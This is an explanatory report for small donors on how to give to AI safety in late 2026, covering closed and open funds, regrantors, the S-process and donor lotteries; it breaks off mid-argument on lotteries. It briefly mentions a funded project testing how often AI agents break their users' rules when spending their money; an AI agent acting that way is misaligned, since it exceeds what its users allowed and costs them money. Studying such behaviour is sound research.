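# Giving to AI safety through a pooled fund or by choosing grantees yourself

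## What can a small donor to AI safety give to, and what has closed?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through accidents, misuse or people losing control of it. Nonprofits do much of this work. They test AI models for dangerous behaviour, look for ways to keep the models controllable, press governments for better policy and train newcomers to the field. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, for instance, raises money from the public for research, field-building and advocacy through its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*.

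A few very large funders supply much of the money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to *Funding* (2026), a list kept by AISafety.com. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and its programme *Navigating Transformative AI* funds technical safety research and policy work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gives large sums. These funders give far more than an ordinary donor can. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies the course of AI development, lists on its page *Our Funding* $6.9 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, another $4.1 million a year later, and $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025.

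A small donor is someone who gives roughly $100 to $50,000 a year, too little to employ anyone to research grants. Direct giving means choosing an organisation, project or person yourself and giving them the money without going through a fund. A pooled fund combines many people's donations and leaves the choice to grantmakers, who assess applications and decide or recommend who gets money. A regrantor is between the two, an individual with a budget of other people's money to grant on their own judgement. Much of the argument about these routes concerns early-stage projects, where a person or new organisation is seeking its first money, often under $150,000.

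### The two funds that closed in 2026

Giving What We Can is a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income and advises them on where to give it. From 2023, it recommended two outside funds to donors worried about global catastrophes. Both closed in 2026, so a lot of advice still in circulation is out of date.

The older of the two was the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds, now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had run since 2017. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 after the fund's managers decided to step back from the work, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*. It no longer takes donations or applications. Old links to the fund now lead to an EA Funds notice, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, which points to the successor fund.

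Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund opened in August 2022 and attracted more than 2,000 donors. Longview closed it to concentrate on advising major donors. The final grant round includes only gifts that were already in progress and arrived by 30 September 2026. Giving What We Can, which collected the money, is contacting people who had set up recurring donations.

### What is still open

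EA Funds launched a replacement, the *Transformative AI Fund*, in the same month that it closed the old fund. "Transformative AI" means AI powerful enough to reshape society. The fund mainly funds early-stage projects in technical safety and AI governance, typically with grants of $10,000 to $150,000. In the launch announcement, EA Funds reported a seed grant of about $1 million, named Lowe Lundin as full-time head, and invited "donors of all sizes".

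The Transformative AI Fund is the closest option to the old Long-Term Future Fund, though different people now choose the grants. Giving What We Can evaluated the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it. Its page about the *Transformative AI Fund* explains that it does not think that verdict carries over, and it expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Until then, a gift is mostly a bet on the new team. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transformative AI Fund* donation page directs donors in the UK and the Netherlands to Giving What We Can, where they can get tax relief.

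A donor who would rather follow the Long-Term Future Fund's old managers can consider the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, is the ARM Fund's managing director, and some of his former colleagues plan to keep making grants through it part-time. The ARM Fund was accepting donations through Every.org in April 2026 and takes no fee. AISafety.com's March 2026 list describes it as closed to applications, but that applies to people seeking grants, not to donors.

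The ARM Fund launched in December 2023, but in March 2026 its home page, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, showed grants the team had made for the Long-Term Future Fund, with announcements of the ARM Fund's own grants to follow "soon". In April, the donation page listed Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, as the fund's host, while the small print still directed the money to a different charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA. These issues hardly matter for a $200 donation, but it is worth emailing before giving $20,000.

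The other two open funds cover more than AI. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* also supports work against pandemics and nuclear war, and until this autumn it passed its money to the two funds that have now closed. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can says it may give a share of the donations received since October to a nuclear weapons policy fund and will hold the rest until it finishes new evaluations in early 2027. The fund is therefore a poor fit for a donor who wants a December gift to reach AI safety work quickly.

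Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, runs the *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, which also accepts donations from the public. AI safety and governance is one of four areas in the *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* behind the fund. Founders Pledge dates three grants to October 2026: $100,000 for dialogues on the nuclear risks of AI, and $80,000 and $70,000 for two projects on how incidents in space might set off a nuclear exchange. These may be excellent grants, but a donor who cares only about AI safety would also be funding a good deal of other work. The matching offer in *Double your donation this Giving Season*, which runs to the end of December, covers gifts to Founders Pledge itself and to its Animal Welfare Fund, but not to this fund.

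Manifund is a website where people post projects in public and ask for money. According to its *Ways to give*, donors can pay into a general pot for regrantors, back one regrantor they trust, or pick a project themselves. Manifund takes up to 5% for its costs, and US donors can deduct the gift from their taxes. Donors who back a regrantor can't veto grants, but they can see afterwards where the money went, since Manifund publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes the regranting programme as a good fit for people earning to give $50,000 or more a year, the very top of the small donor's range, but the website options have no such threshold.

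A donor can also give directly to an organisation. Most established AI safety nonprofits accept gifts from the public, and published lists offer a starting point. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) sorts organisations by the kind of work they do and bolds those he most confidently suggests for "straightforward modest donations" from people who share the organisations' goals and worldview.

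| Route | Who decides | Minimum gift | What it funds | Open to gifts in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (2017–2026) | Part-time grantmakers at EA Funds | – | Small and early-stage projects, latterly mostly AI safety | No, closed August 2026 |
| Emerging Challenges Fund (2022–2026) | Longview Philanthropy's staff | – | Organisations working on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons | No; final grant round in late 2026 |
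| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time grantmakers at EA Funds | None stated | Early-stage projects in AI safety and governance | Yes |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Part-time grantmakers, some from the Long-Term Future Fund | None stated | Technical AI safety research, policy, training of researchers | Yes, as of April 2026 |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Giving What We Can's researchers, relying on outside grantmakers | None stated | AI, pandemics, nuclear war | Yes, but some money will wait until 2027 |
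| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Founders Pledge's researchers | None stated | AI, nuclear risk, great-power conflict, biosecurity | Yes |
| Manifund | A regrantor, or the donor | None stated on the website | Publicly posted projects, many in AI safety | Yes |
| Direct gift | The donor | Depends on the organisation | Whatever the donor picks | Yes |

### Well-known routes that a small donor cannot use

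The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which appears on most lists of AI safety funders, distributes the money of a few large funders, though its name suggests that one could pay into it. It uses the S-process, a procedure that turns funders' budgets and evaluators' rankings of applicants into a list of grants. The 2025 round had one funder, Jaan Tallinn. Twelve evaluators took part, and the round ended with recommendations for $34.33 million of his money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

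Small donors can affect where some of that money goes through matching pledges, which made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 total. Tallinn promised to add a set amount to each dollar given by outside donors, such as 50 cents or three dollars, up to a cap for each organisation. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had a pledge of $428,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had one of nearly $1.4 million. Donors who already plan to give to a particular organisation can ask whether it still has an unfilled pledge.

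Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, uses a version of the same procedure and welcomes "anyone giving away $100k+ per year". Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, sets no strict entry requirement, but he wants new funders to see a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. The tentative list for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others put in as much, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million from the ARM Fund, and roughly $100,000 from the smallest named donor. A few hundred dollars given to the ARM Fund may therefore end up in a Lightcone round, though the donor will have no say in it.

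Donor lotteries have closed for a different reason: nobody regularly runs one any more. In a donor lottery, each person's chance of directing the whole pot is proportional to what they paid in. Giving What We Can held its last draw on 29 January 2025. Lorenzo Buonanno, one of the organisers, reported under the original announcement, Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno's *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2024), that 21 donors had paid in $108,577.65 and that an anonymous winner got to recommend where $200,000 should go. Giving What We Can then dropped the lottery along with nine other initiatives. When someone asked about another lottery in December 2025, Buonanno replied that donors could perhaps organise one themselves if enough were interested.

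### AISafety.com's donation guide, and what has lapsed

AISafety.com's *Donation guide* (last updated June 2025) is one widely useful attempt to turn these options into advice. It sorts donors by the size of their gift and then by how much time they have. For gifts of $1 to $1,000, it gives quite different advice for each of four levels of time.

For donors with less than an hour to spend, the guide recommends delegating the decision by giving to a fund, such as the ARM Fund, or entering a donor lottery, because experienced grantmakers already know of more good opportunities than they can fund. For donors with one to fifty hours, it also suggests choosing a specific project, with Manifund as a place to browse, or letting an acquaintance whose opinion on AI safety they trust make the decision.

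The next level is for people who make an ongoing commitment. They should read about the problem, get to know the community, perhaps talk to researchers in the comments on LessWrong, and then give to the people who seem to be doing the best work, with a pooled fund as the fallback. The advice is much the same for those who make AI safety a major focus, but they might also consider spending the money on their own work in the field.

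This progression rests on the claim that large grantmakers have little time for each dollar they give away, so a donor who studies the field may find things they miss. Such a donor gives, in the guide's words, "not just your money but your cognition". But fifty hours of research, valued at $20 an hour, is worth $1,000, as much as the largest gift this part of the guide covers. That much research makes much less sense for a single donation than for a donor who expects to give for many years, enjoys the work, or can share what they learn.

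Several of the guide's suggestions no longer work. It recommends a donor lottery at all four levels, but the last regular one was held five months before the guide was updated. For readers with more than an hour, it also suggests GiveWiki and the Nonlinear Network, two platforms for choosing projects. AISafety.com's own *Funding* list now marks GiveWiki as no longer active and dates the Nonlinear Network's last round to 2024. That list is also out of date, since in March 2026 it showed the Long-Term Future Fund as open to applications, and the fund closed five months later. For a donor with less than an hour, the guide's only advice that still works is to pick a fund. The Transformative AI Fund, which the guide doesn't name, is now another AI-only fund to consider.

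## How do expert-run funds choose grants, and how good is the evidence for them?

Donors who give through a fund let its grantmakers choose the grantees, so it helps to know who the grantmakers are and how much time they spend choosing. The Long-Term Future Fund is a good example because its managers wrote openly about how they worked, including what they were unhappy with.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund made a grant

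Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. It ran three application rounds a year until Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, began accepting applications at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) guessed that this change helped a lot because it brought in projects that had nowhere else to apply.

Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, described its process in a comment under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an applicant's angry forum post about a sister fund. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, who questioned the applicant and checked references. The other managers then voted, the chair reviewed the assessment, outside advisers looked it over, and the applicant got an answer, subject to a legal check. But according to Bergal, only one manager looked at most applications in 2023, with Bergal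 as a second check. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, and most had main jobs in the field. In 2020, they funded 34 of 211 applications. In the year to March 2023, they funded 263 of 878 applications, granting about $9.1 million in total.

The bar for funding rose after that. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an acceptance rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 19.3% for the next eleven months, with 141 grants averaging about $38,000. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the field, had collapsed in late 2022, leaving more applicants competing for less money.

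After paying a grant, the fund usually listed it in a public database. It used to publish fuller explanations, but Bergal stopped requiring them when the managers were struggling to keep up with applications. The fund also let grantees ask for their grants not to be reported publicly. In the period to April 2023, 52 grantees did so, and their grants totalled $1.41 million. Bergal argued that both changes helped the fund make more and better grants, but accepted that others might value openness more.

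The Long-Term Future Fund's managers tried to show donors what an extra dollar would buy. *The grant decision boundary* lists applications they narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for an independent researcher working on how to detect deception. The managers fictionalised the entries to protect applicants, so donors can get a sense of the fund's standard but can't look up what happened to any applicant.

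In all, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was roughly $42,000. Bergal's list of the fund's best public grants includes Robert Miles's videos explaining AI risk, the interview podcast AXRP, and SERI MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund made fewer, larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview's staff sought out established organisations and spent more time on each grant. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), they also considered whether a project has a public case that would persuade a wide range of donors, and whether it would benefit from having many separate supporters. The Long-Term Future Fund applied neither test. The second matters to groups that need to show they are independent of AI companies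 and large funders. Longview made six grants from the fund in 2025, to groups working on AI policy in the US and Europe, talks between the US and China, and tests of what AI systems can do. Over its four years, the fund granted more than $3.5 million.

### The argument for giving through a fund

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it gave three reasons why most individual donors would achieve more through a fund than on their own.

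One is deal flow, the stream of funding opportunities that a grantmaker or donor sees. People giving alone tend to hear about organisations with communications staff and good connections, which are often the ones that need money least. They are unlikely to hear about someone who wants $25,000 to try out an idea. The Long-Term Future Fund had 878 applicants in a year, and hardly any small donor could find that many, let alone read their proposals.

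Another argument for funds is expertise. Grantmakers who have read thousands of applications and tracked the results should be better at spotting gaps in the field and judging people. This argument is weaker for the new fund, because the old managers did most of that reading, though its head, Lowe Lundin, ran an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. There is also little public evidence that even the old fund tracked results systematically.

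The last reason is that a fund can spend less on administering each grant, because it can use one system for checks, payments and reports, whereas a donor acting alone has to start from scratch each time. The saving is much larger for a donor who wants to back an unknown researcher than for someone giving $500 to an established charity through its website.

EA Funds concedes that some well-informed, well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would. It also warns that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing, and that a few big successes will have to make up for the rest. It will rarely grant more than $300,000, because it thinks larger funders already serve established organisations well and find small grants awkward to make.

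Lundin's team has promised quarterly reports with breakdowns of its grants and sample explanations, and asks donors to judge it by those rather than by the launch announcement. The first report was promised before the end of 2026 but had apparently not come out by early December, so donors giving this month probably have to decide without it.

### How the grantees fared

The most direct test of a fund is to check what its grantees did. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) does this for 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund paid out the money.

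| Outcome | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately takes risks. The table looks somewhat better when counted by number of grants, since 11 of the 23 did as well as expected or better, or 11 of 17 excluding the six he could learn little about. People who already had experience with the work they proposed did noticeably better.

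This was quick work, mostly searches of Google and two forums. He followed up on some of the grantees who had left few traces online and found that a number had produced something unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Even the clear successes are hard to value. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors, which is how the views would matter for AI safety.

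Sempere didn't look at how rejected applicants fared or at what donors choosing for themselves achieved over the same years, and a donor deciding between a fund and their own judgement needs that comparison. If a few grants account for most of the value, a sample of 23 could also easily miss them. The study is decent evidence that the managers weren't wasting money, but it is no evidence that they chose better than a careful amateur would. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done a similar study.

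### Giving What We Can's evaluations

In 2023, Giving What We Can's researchers instead mainly examined how the two funds made decisions, and they had access to some private documents. They ended up recommending both funds and splitting the Risks and Resilience Fund's money equally between them.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) draws on partial access to information on all of the fund's grants, and on some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations from across Longview's work. It also draws on internal procedures and a list of advisers. Townsend was impressed by how Longview weighed the case against a grant as well as the case for it.

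The report acknowledges that the researchers took much of this on trust. One of the two grants it describes in detail was in a technical area they didn't know, so they could follow the argument but had to take most of its premises from Longview and its advisers. For the other, they checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them. Longview itself checked its forecasts only when it was renewing a grant. The researchers saw only one case in which Longview had seriously considered a grant and then turned it down, which is little evidence of how well it decides what to reject.

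They also had to consider fungibility, which is how much a gift replaces money that another funder would have given. Longview acknowledged that this would happen with many of the fund's grants. In such cases, a small donor's gift frees up the other funder's money, so its value depends on what that funder does with the money. Townsend saw a good deal of indirect evidence that Longview coordinated with other funders, but hadn't checked detailed examples. He thought gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund were more likely to pay for projects that would otherwise go unfunded.

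Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. The researchers wanted faster replies and better records of why the managers made each grant. Poor records are a problem for donors too, because nobody can later check reasoning that a manager never wrote down.

These recommendations are weaker than the label "top-rated" suggests. The researchers spent an average of about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. They looked at only two funds in this area and knew of no clearly better option, but they hadn't yet examined Founders Pledge's fund. They couldn't say which of the two funds made better use of an extra dollar. Giving What We Can also had a stake in the result, which Townsend disclosed prominently. It had started Longview's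 fund, asked Longview to run it and written its public grant reports. During the evaluation, it gave up its role in the fund's communications.

### Why the managers stopped

In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), Parikh gives his own reasons for leaving and notes that his colleagues may see things differently. He doubts that the field's main constraint is a shortage of time to assess grants. He thinks it needs more people who can notice an underrated idea and act on it quickly, and that full-time grantmaking prepares people poorly for this. He argues that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely know any area deeply enough to back an idea that others look down on.

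The Long-Term Future Fund had tried to get around this by relying on people who did the work themselves and made grants on the side. But those people had other work, which they often considered more valuable, and dedicated staff can handle a stream of small applications much more easily. Three years earlier, Bergal had similarly concluded that part-time grantmakers who had another job and no real manager found it hard to keep regular hours or meet deadlines.

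The new fund has chosen to use full-time staff, which should help with speed and record-keeping. Parikh's argument implies that this will also lead to shallower judgement, but donors can only learn whether it does from the grants.

His other complaint is about legal friction. Some of the grants that excited him most went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy advocacy, and these took a lot of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time, he let the centre's constraints shape what he would consider. He thinks this trade is reasonable for the centre but doesn't want to make it himself. But donors gave to this fund so that it would find unusual early-stage grants, and the Transformative AI Fund is part of the same organisation. Such grants remain within its scope, and Parikh understands that staff are working on ways to make them easier.

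Longview Philanthropy said it turned to major donors because a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention. The sums make the choice easy to understand, since Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, while the public fund's donors contributed $1.5 million that year. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund, aimed at people giving over $100,000, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund's first report is available only to potential donors of that size. Longview's grantmakers still make grants, but small donors can no longer give to a general fund they run.

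### Slow replies and close connections

Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund often complained about delays. One commenter under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* described waiting four months for a decision and getting no reply to emails. Such delays matter to donors too, because a promising researcher who hears nothing may take another job.

Bergal accepted much of the blame. She gave a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, and an average of 54 days over the fund's whole history, raised by a few very long waits. Parikh later gave a lower median of 20 days, which covered applications to all of EA Funds in the previous 90 days. A commenter objected to his method because an application submitted last month can't yet have waited three months. Parikh replied that counting only finished or only open cases changed the results by at most ten days,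 though that is half the median he reported. He agreed that a few very slow cases made the experience much worse for applicants. The new fund's team calls quick replies a top priority but won't yet promise a specific response time.

Conflicts of interest are harder for an outsider to assess. In a comment on Bergal's post, a former manager of the fund explained why they had decided not to return. They had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, and wanted the fund to hire full-time managers from a wider pool.

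The same worry came up when the fund closed. Parikh and his colleagues decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was also one of the fund's managers. Lightcone waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader welcomed this but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable so long as everyone recognised it. That seems fair, since the people who know a researcher's work best have often worked with them, but donors then have to trust the managers to judge their friends' work honestly.

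### Who owns a track record?

EA Funds could have given the new team the old fund's name. Parikh opposed this because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Under the old name, Lundin would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that he hadn't earned.

If Parikh is right, the 820 grants are little evidence of how well Lundin will choose. They are better evidence about Parikh, Habryka and the others, some of whom still make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Even there, a donor has to check who did what and when, because the Long-Term Future Fund's management changed several times while its name stayed the same. At least five managers left while Bergal was there. Commenters on Sempere's study likewise noted that by 2021 the fund was already quite different from the one whose grants he had examined.

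Some useful things carry over from the old team to the new one. The new fund has the same kind of open application form, the backing of an established organisation, and Parikh as an adviser. Giving What We Can also takes it as a good sign that the new fund's seed grant came from money the old managers could have spent on grants of their own choosing. It's a modest sign, since those managers also wanted people with early-stage projects to still have somewhere to apply. A donor can reasonably start small and read the first few quarterly reports before giving more.

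### Waiting for an outside check

Donors have no up-to-date independent verdict on any open fund for AI safety. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered two organisations, both in global health. In 2026, its researchers approached eight groups working on catastrophic risks, hoping to examine several, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. They aimed for a result by December, but none seems to have appeared in the first days of the month. Even a favourable result would not be evidence about AI grants.

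Meanwhile, the Risks and Resilience Fund has little to base its grants on. Gifts that arrived before October 2026 still go to the final grant rounds of the two closed funds. Even if the nuclear fund passes, Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give it the whole balance of later gifts, since donors disagree about which risks matter most. The researchers would rather hold the money than choose sooner with less information, and Giving What We Can expects normal quarterly grants to resume from the second quarter of 2027. Longview suggested the Risks and Resilience Fund to its former donors, but acknowledged that it hadn't evaluated the fund in depth and that some of the fund's money had been going to Longview's own fund.

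When the researchers examine the Transformative AI Fund, it will have been making grants for only a few months. Those grants will be too few and too recent to show many results, so the researchers will again have to judge mostly by the team's reasoning. They accept that they may find no fund they can rely on, in which case they expect to choose grants for the Risks and Resilience Fund themselves, with advice from experts in the field.

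## How do regrantors, the S-process and donor lotteries divide the decision?

Instead of delegating to a committee of grantmakers, donors can rely on one person's judgement (a regrantor), combine the rankings of several people (the S-process), or draw lots to decide which donor does the research (a donor lottery). Of these three, only regranting is open to small donors today, but the other two deal with problems that every donor has, and the S-process still allocates tens of millions of dollars.

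### Trusting one person with the money

A regrantor can approve a grant without persuading a committee, which suits requests too small or too odd to be worth a meeting. In mid-2026, one researcher on Manifund was asking for $2,050 to present a workshop paper on language models in Seoul. Other projects listed there included a test of how often AI agents break their users' rules when spending the users' money, and a tool for refusing AI output that drifts from who a person is, described as "validated on one case". A donor who backs a regrantor leaves it to them to sort through such requests.

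Grants chosen by one person can closely reflect that person's views. Max Harms manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes two rounds of prizes, $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, shared among about two dozen researchers. Harms passed over the best-known names because he wanted to reward people who hadn't yet "made it", and he wrote that the awards reflected only his own perspective. A committee might have talked him out of some of these choices, for better or worse.

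In *A Donor's Biggest Decision* (2026), an anonymous donor writing as regrantorfan makes the general case for delegating. People hire plumbers and surgeons because specialists do the job better than hobbyists, and regrantorfan thinks the same is true of giving. Choosing your own charities is like picking your own stocks. Donors can also give badly for years without noticing, because they never feel the consequences of their mistakes. But regrantorfan uses "regrantors" to mean pooled funds with professional staff, so the argument supports the Transformative AI Fund at least as well as it supports an individual on Manifund who may have another job.

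A donor who delegates the decision still has to judge whoever makes it. regrantorfan would check what a fund's past grants achieved, which ones failed and what it turned down. But regrantorfan concedes that this is harder in AI safety than in global health, because there are fewer funds, they disagree more and their records are harder to assess. A donor can't see whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely. regrantorfan also warns against trusting a friend's recommendation without research, yet a small donor's confidence in a particular regrantor will often come from knowing them or their friends.

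The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures allow a rough check on quick individual decisions. Before the fund's main round, people with their own budgets can make "speculation grants" to applicants. In 2025, $6.15 million of the money the round eventually recommended had already gone out this way. Seven recipients on the fund's list had received more in speculation grants than the round then recommended for them, by about $590,000 in total. The largest gap was for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 against a recommendation of $85,000.

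That overshoot is fairly small, but the comparison is biased in favor of the quick decisions. The list includes only applicants that received a recommendation, so it omits any speculation grants to projects the evaluators rejected outright. Applicants also needed approval for a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in the round, so the quick decisions had already influenced which applicants the evaluators considered. And agreement between two sets of insiders is weak evidence of what the grants achieved.

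Lightcone Commons has a similar check in its scheme for individual grantors. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 straight away and the next round allocates money to that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Lightcone Commons also encourages funders to give more to grantors whose choices the evaluators rate highly, and to refund part of the cost of near misses. A grantor whose picks nobody else likes will eventually run out of money. This should remove careless grantors, but it could also discourage the unpopular bets that are a main reason for using individual grantors.

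A regrantor working alone may also miss warnings about an applicant. Young (2026) suspects in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field is returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when FTX's Future Fund gave money away through individuals. He would like a way to report concerns about people, but doesn't know how to build one without a chilling effect. In reply, Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suggested an "AI safety court" to rule on allegations. Nothing like it exists yet, so donors rely on their regrantor to ask others about applicants.

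### How the S-process combines several judgements

The first dollar given to a project usually does more good than the last. Each evaluator in the S-process therefore estimates the marginal value of money to each applicant, meaning how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has.

Suppose an evaluator rates two applicants on an invented scale of points per dollar. Alpha's first $50,000, which would pay for a researcher, rates 10, and its next $50,000 rates 4. Beta's first $80,000 rates 6, and anything beyond that rates 2. With $100,000 to give, the evaluator would fund Alpha's first $50,000 and give the rest to Beta. With $180,000, Beta would get its full $80,000 and Alpha would also get its second $50,000. The same estimates work for any budget, which matters because evaluators don't know in advance how much money they will direct.

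Funders then do the same for evaluators. A funder might follow Alice's advice for the first $500,000 and then split further money between Alice's and Bob's suggestions, because Alice's remaining ones look no better than Bob's best. An algorithm turns these judgments into grants. In the version the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, it cycles through the evaluators, each time directing some money according to that evaluator's estimates. Funders can try different choices and see where their money would go before settling on one. On Lightcone Commons, they can also skip the evaluators and rank projects themselves.

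When several funders want to support the same project, Lightcone splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one funder has $1 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000.

| Part of the project's budget | Funder with $1 million pays | Funder with $3 million pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to fund | $25,000 | $75,000 |
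| Next $50,000, which only the larger funder wants | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $125,000 |

The project gets $150,000, the most that either funder thought it should have. If the smaller funder had been the keener one, each would have paid $75,000.

This rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for each other. Lightcone Commons points out that donors, unlike investors in a promising company, would rather go last. If another donor pays for a project they both like, they can spend their own money on things that only they care about. Without the rule, the smaller funder could wait for the larger one to pay the whole $150,000 and save $25,000. If both wait, the project may get nothing. With the rule, both state what they want in the same round, and their budgets determine the split.

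The smaller funder could still cheat by pretending not to care about the project, which would again leave the larger one to pay for all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the process to some extent, but thinks they can't do so without it being obvious. Lightcone shows each funder's and evaluator's rankings to the others by default, and a round closes only when every funder approves their own final grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone permanently bars anyone who doesn't. Such norms are easier to enforce among a dozen people who know each other than among the many newly rich donors Mowshowitz expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create.

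### What the S-process has funded, and where it strains

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how far the S-process can depart from a committee's consensus. Six evaluators worked on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. The fund had expected the freedom evaluators to direct $2–4 million of Jaan Tallinn's money, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the main track. The fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million.

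A project could get funded even if only one group of evaluators was enthusiastic about it. The freedom evaluators supplied $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main track supplied the other $46,000, although the institute's president, Nate Soares, was one of its evaluators. The fund added a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates, to give some weight to broader agreement. This simulated evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit.

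By 2026, the evaluators were struggling with the workload. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, reports that they each had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications, even after an initial filter. That allows less than nine minutes per application, even if they spend no time on discussion. He has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the volume, and he accepted the specific criticisms in a separate post by someone he calls Zack. He still supports the process overall, and he saw many more good projects in 2026 than the round could fund.

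Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, and its staff read and rate every application first. This should make the work manageable, but it gives the staff some influence over which applications evaluators notice. One commenter on the launch announcement asked how much the staff's criteria would affect where the money went.

Funders pay 5% on top of their grants: 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow, with discounts for very large sums. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. That is decent pay for work that many people have done on the side. But it rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, whether or not their grants turn out well.

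Lightcone has decided its first round of grants and published a report on the results, which small donors can look through for ideas. Oliver Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written by one of the evaluators, combines an update on Lightcone Commons with suggestions for people choosing where to give.

Small donors may find fewer matching offers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process gave applicants a boost if they took part of their money as a matching pledge, because the pledge would draw in outside donations. Lightcone gives no such boost, and Habryka doesn't expect many applicants to ask for pledges. If more of Tallinn's money moves to Lightcone, small donors may lose one of their few ways to influence where it goes.

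Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators should spend about 10 hours deciding whom to follow, or about 50 hours choosing grants directly. Ten hours is very little for someone giving $100,000, but a lot for someone giving $500.

### Why a lottery can make research worthwhile

Donor lotteries are a way round this problem. Carl Shulman, a researcher who helped popularise them in 2016, argued that small donors could do better by accepting a small chance of directing a large sum, because the winner would have good reason to research the decision properly.

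Suppose a donor has $2,000, and 20 hours of research would improve the value of a gift by 20%. If the donor gives directly, the research adds the equivalent of $400, or $20 an hour. Many people could do more good by working those hours and donating their wages.

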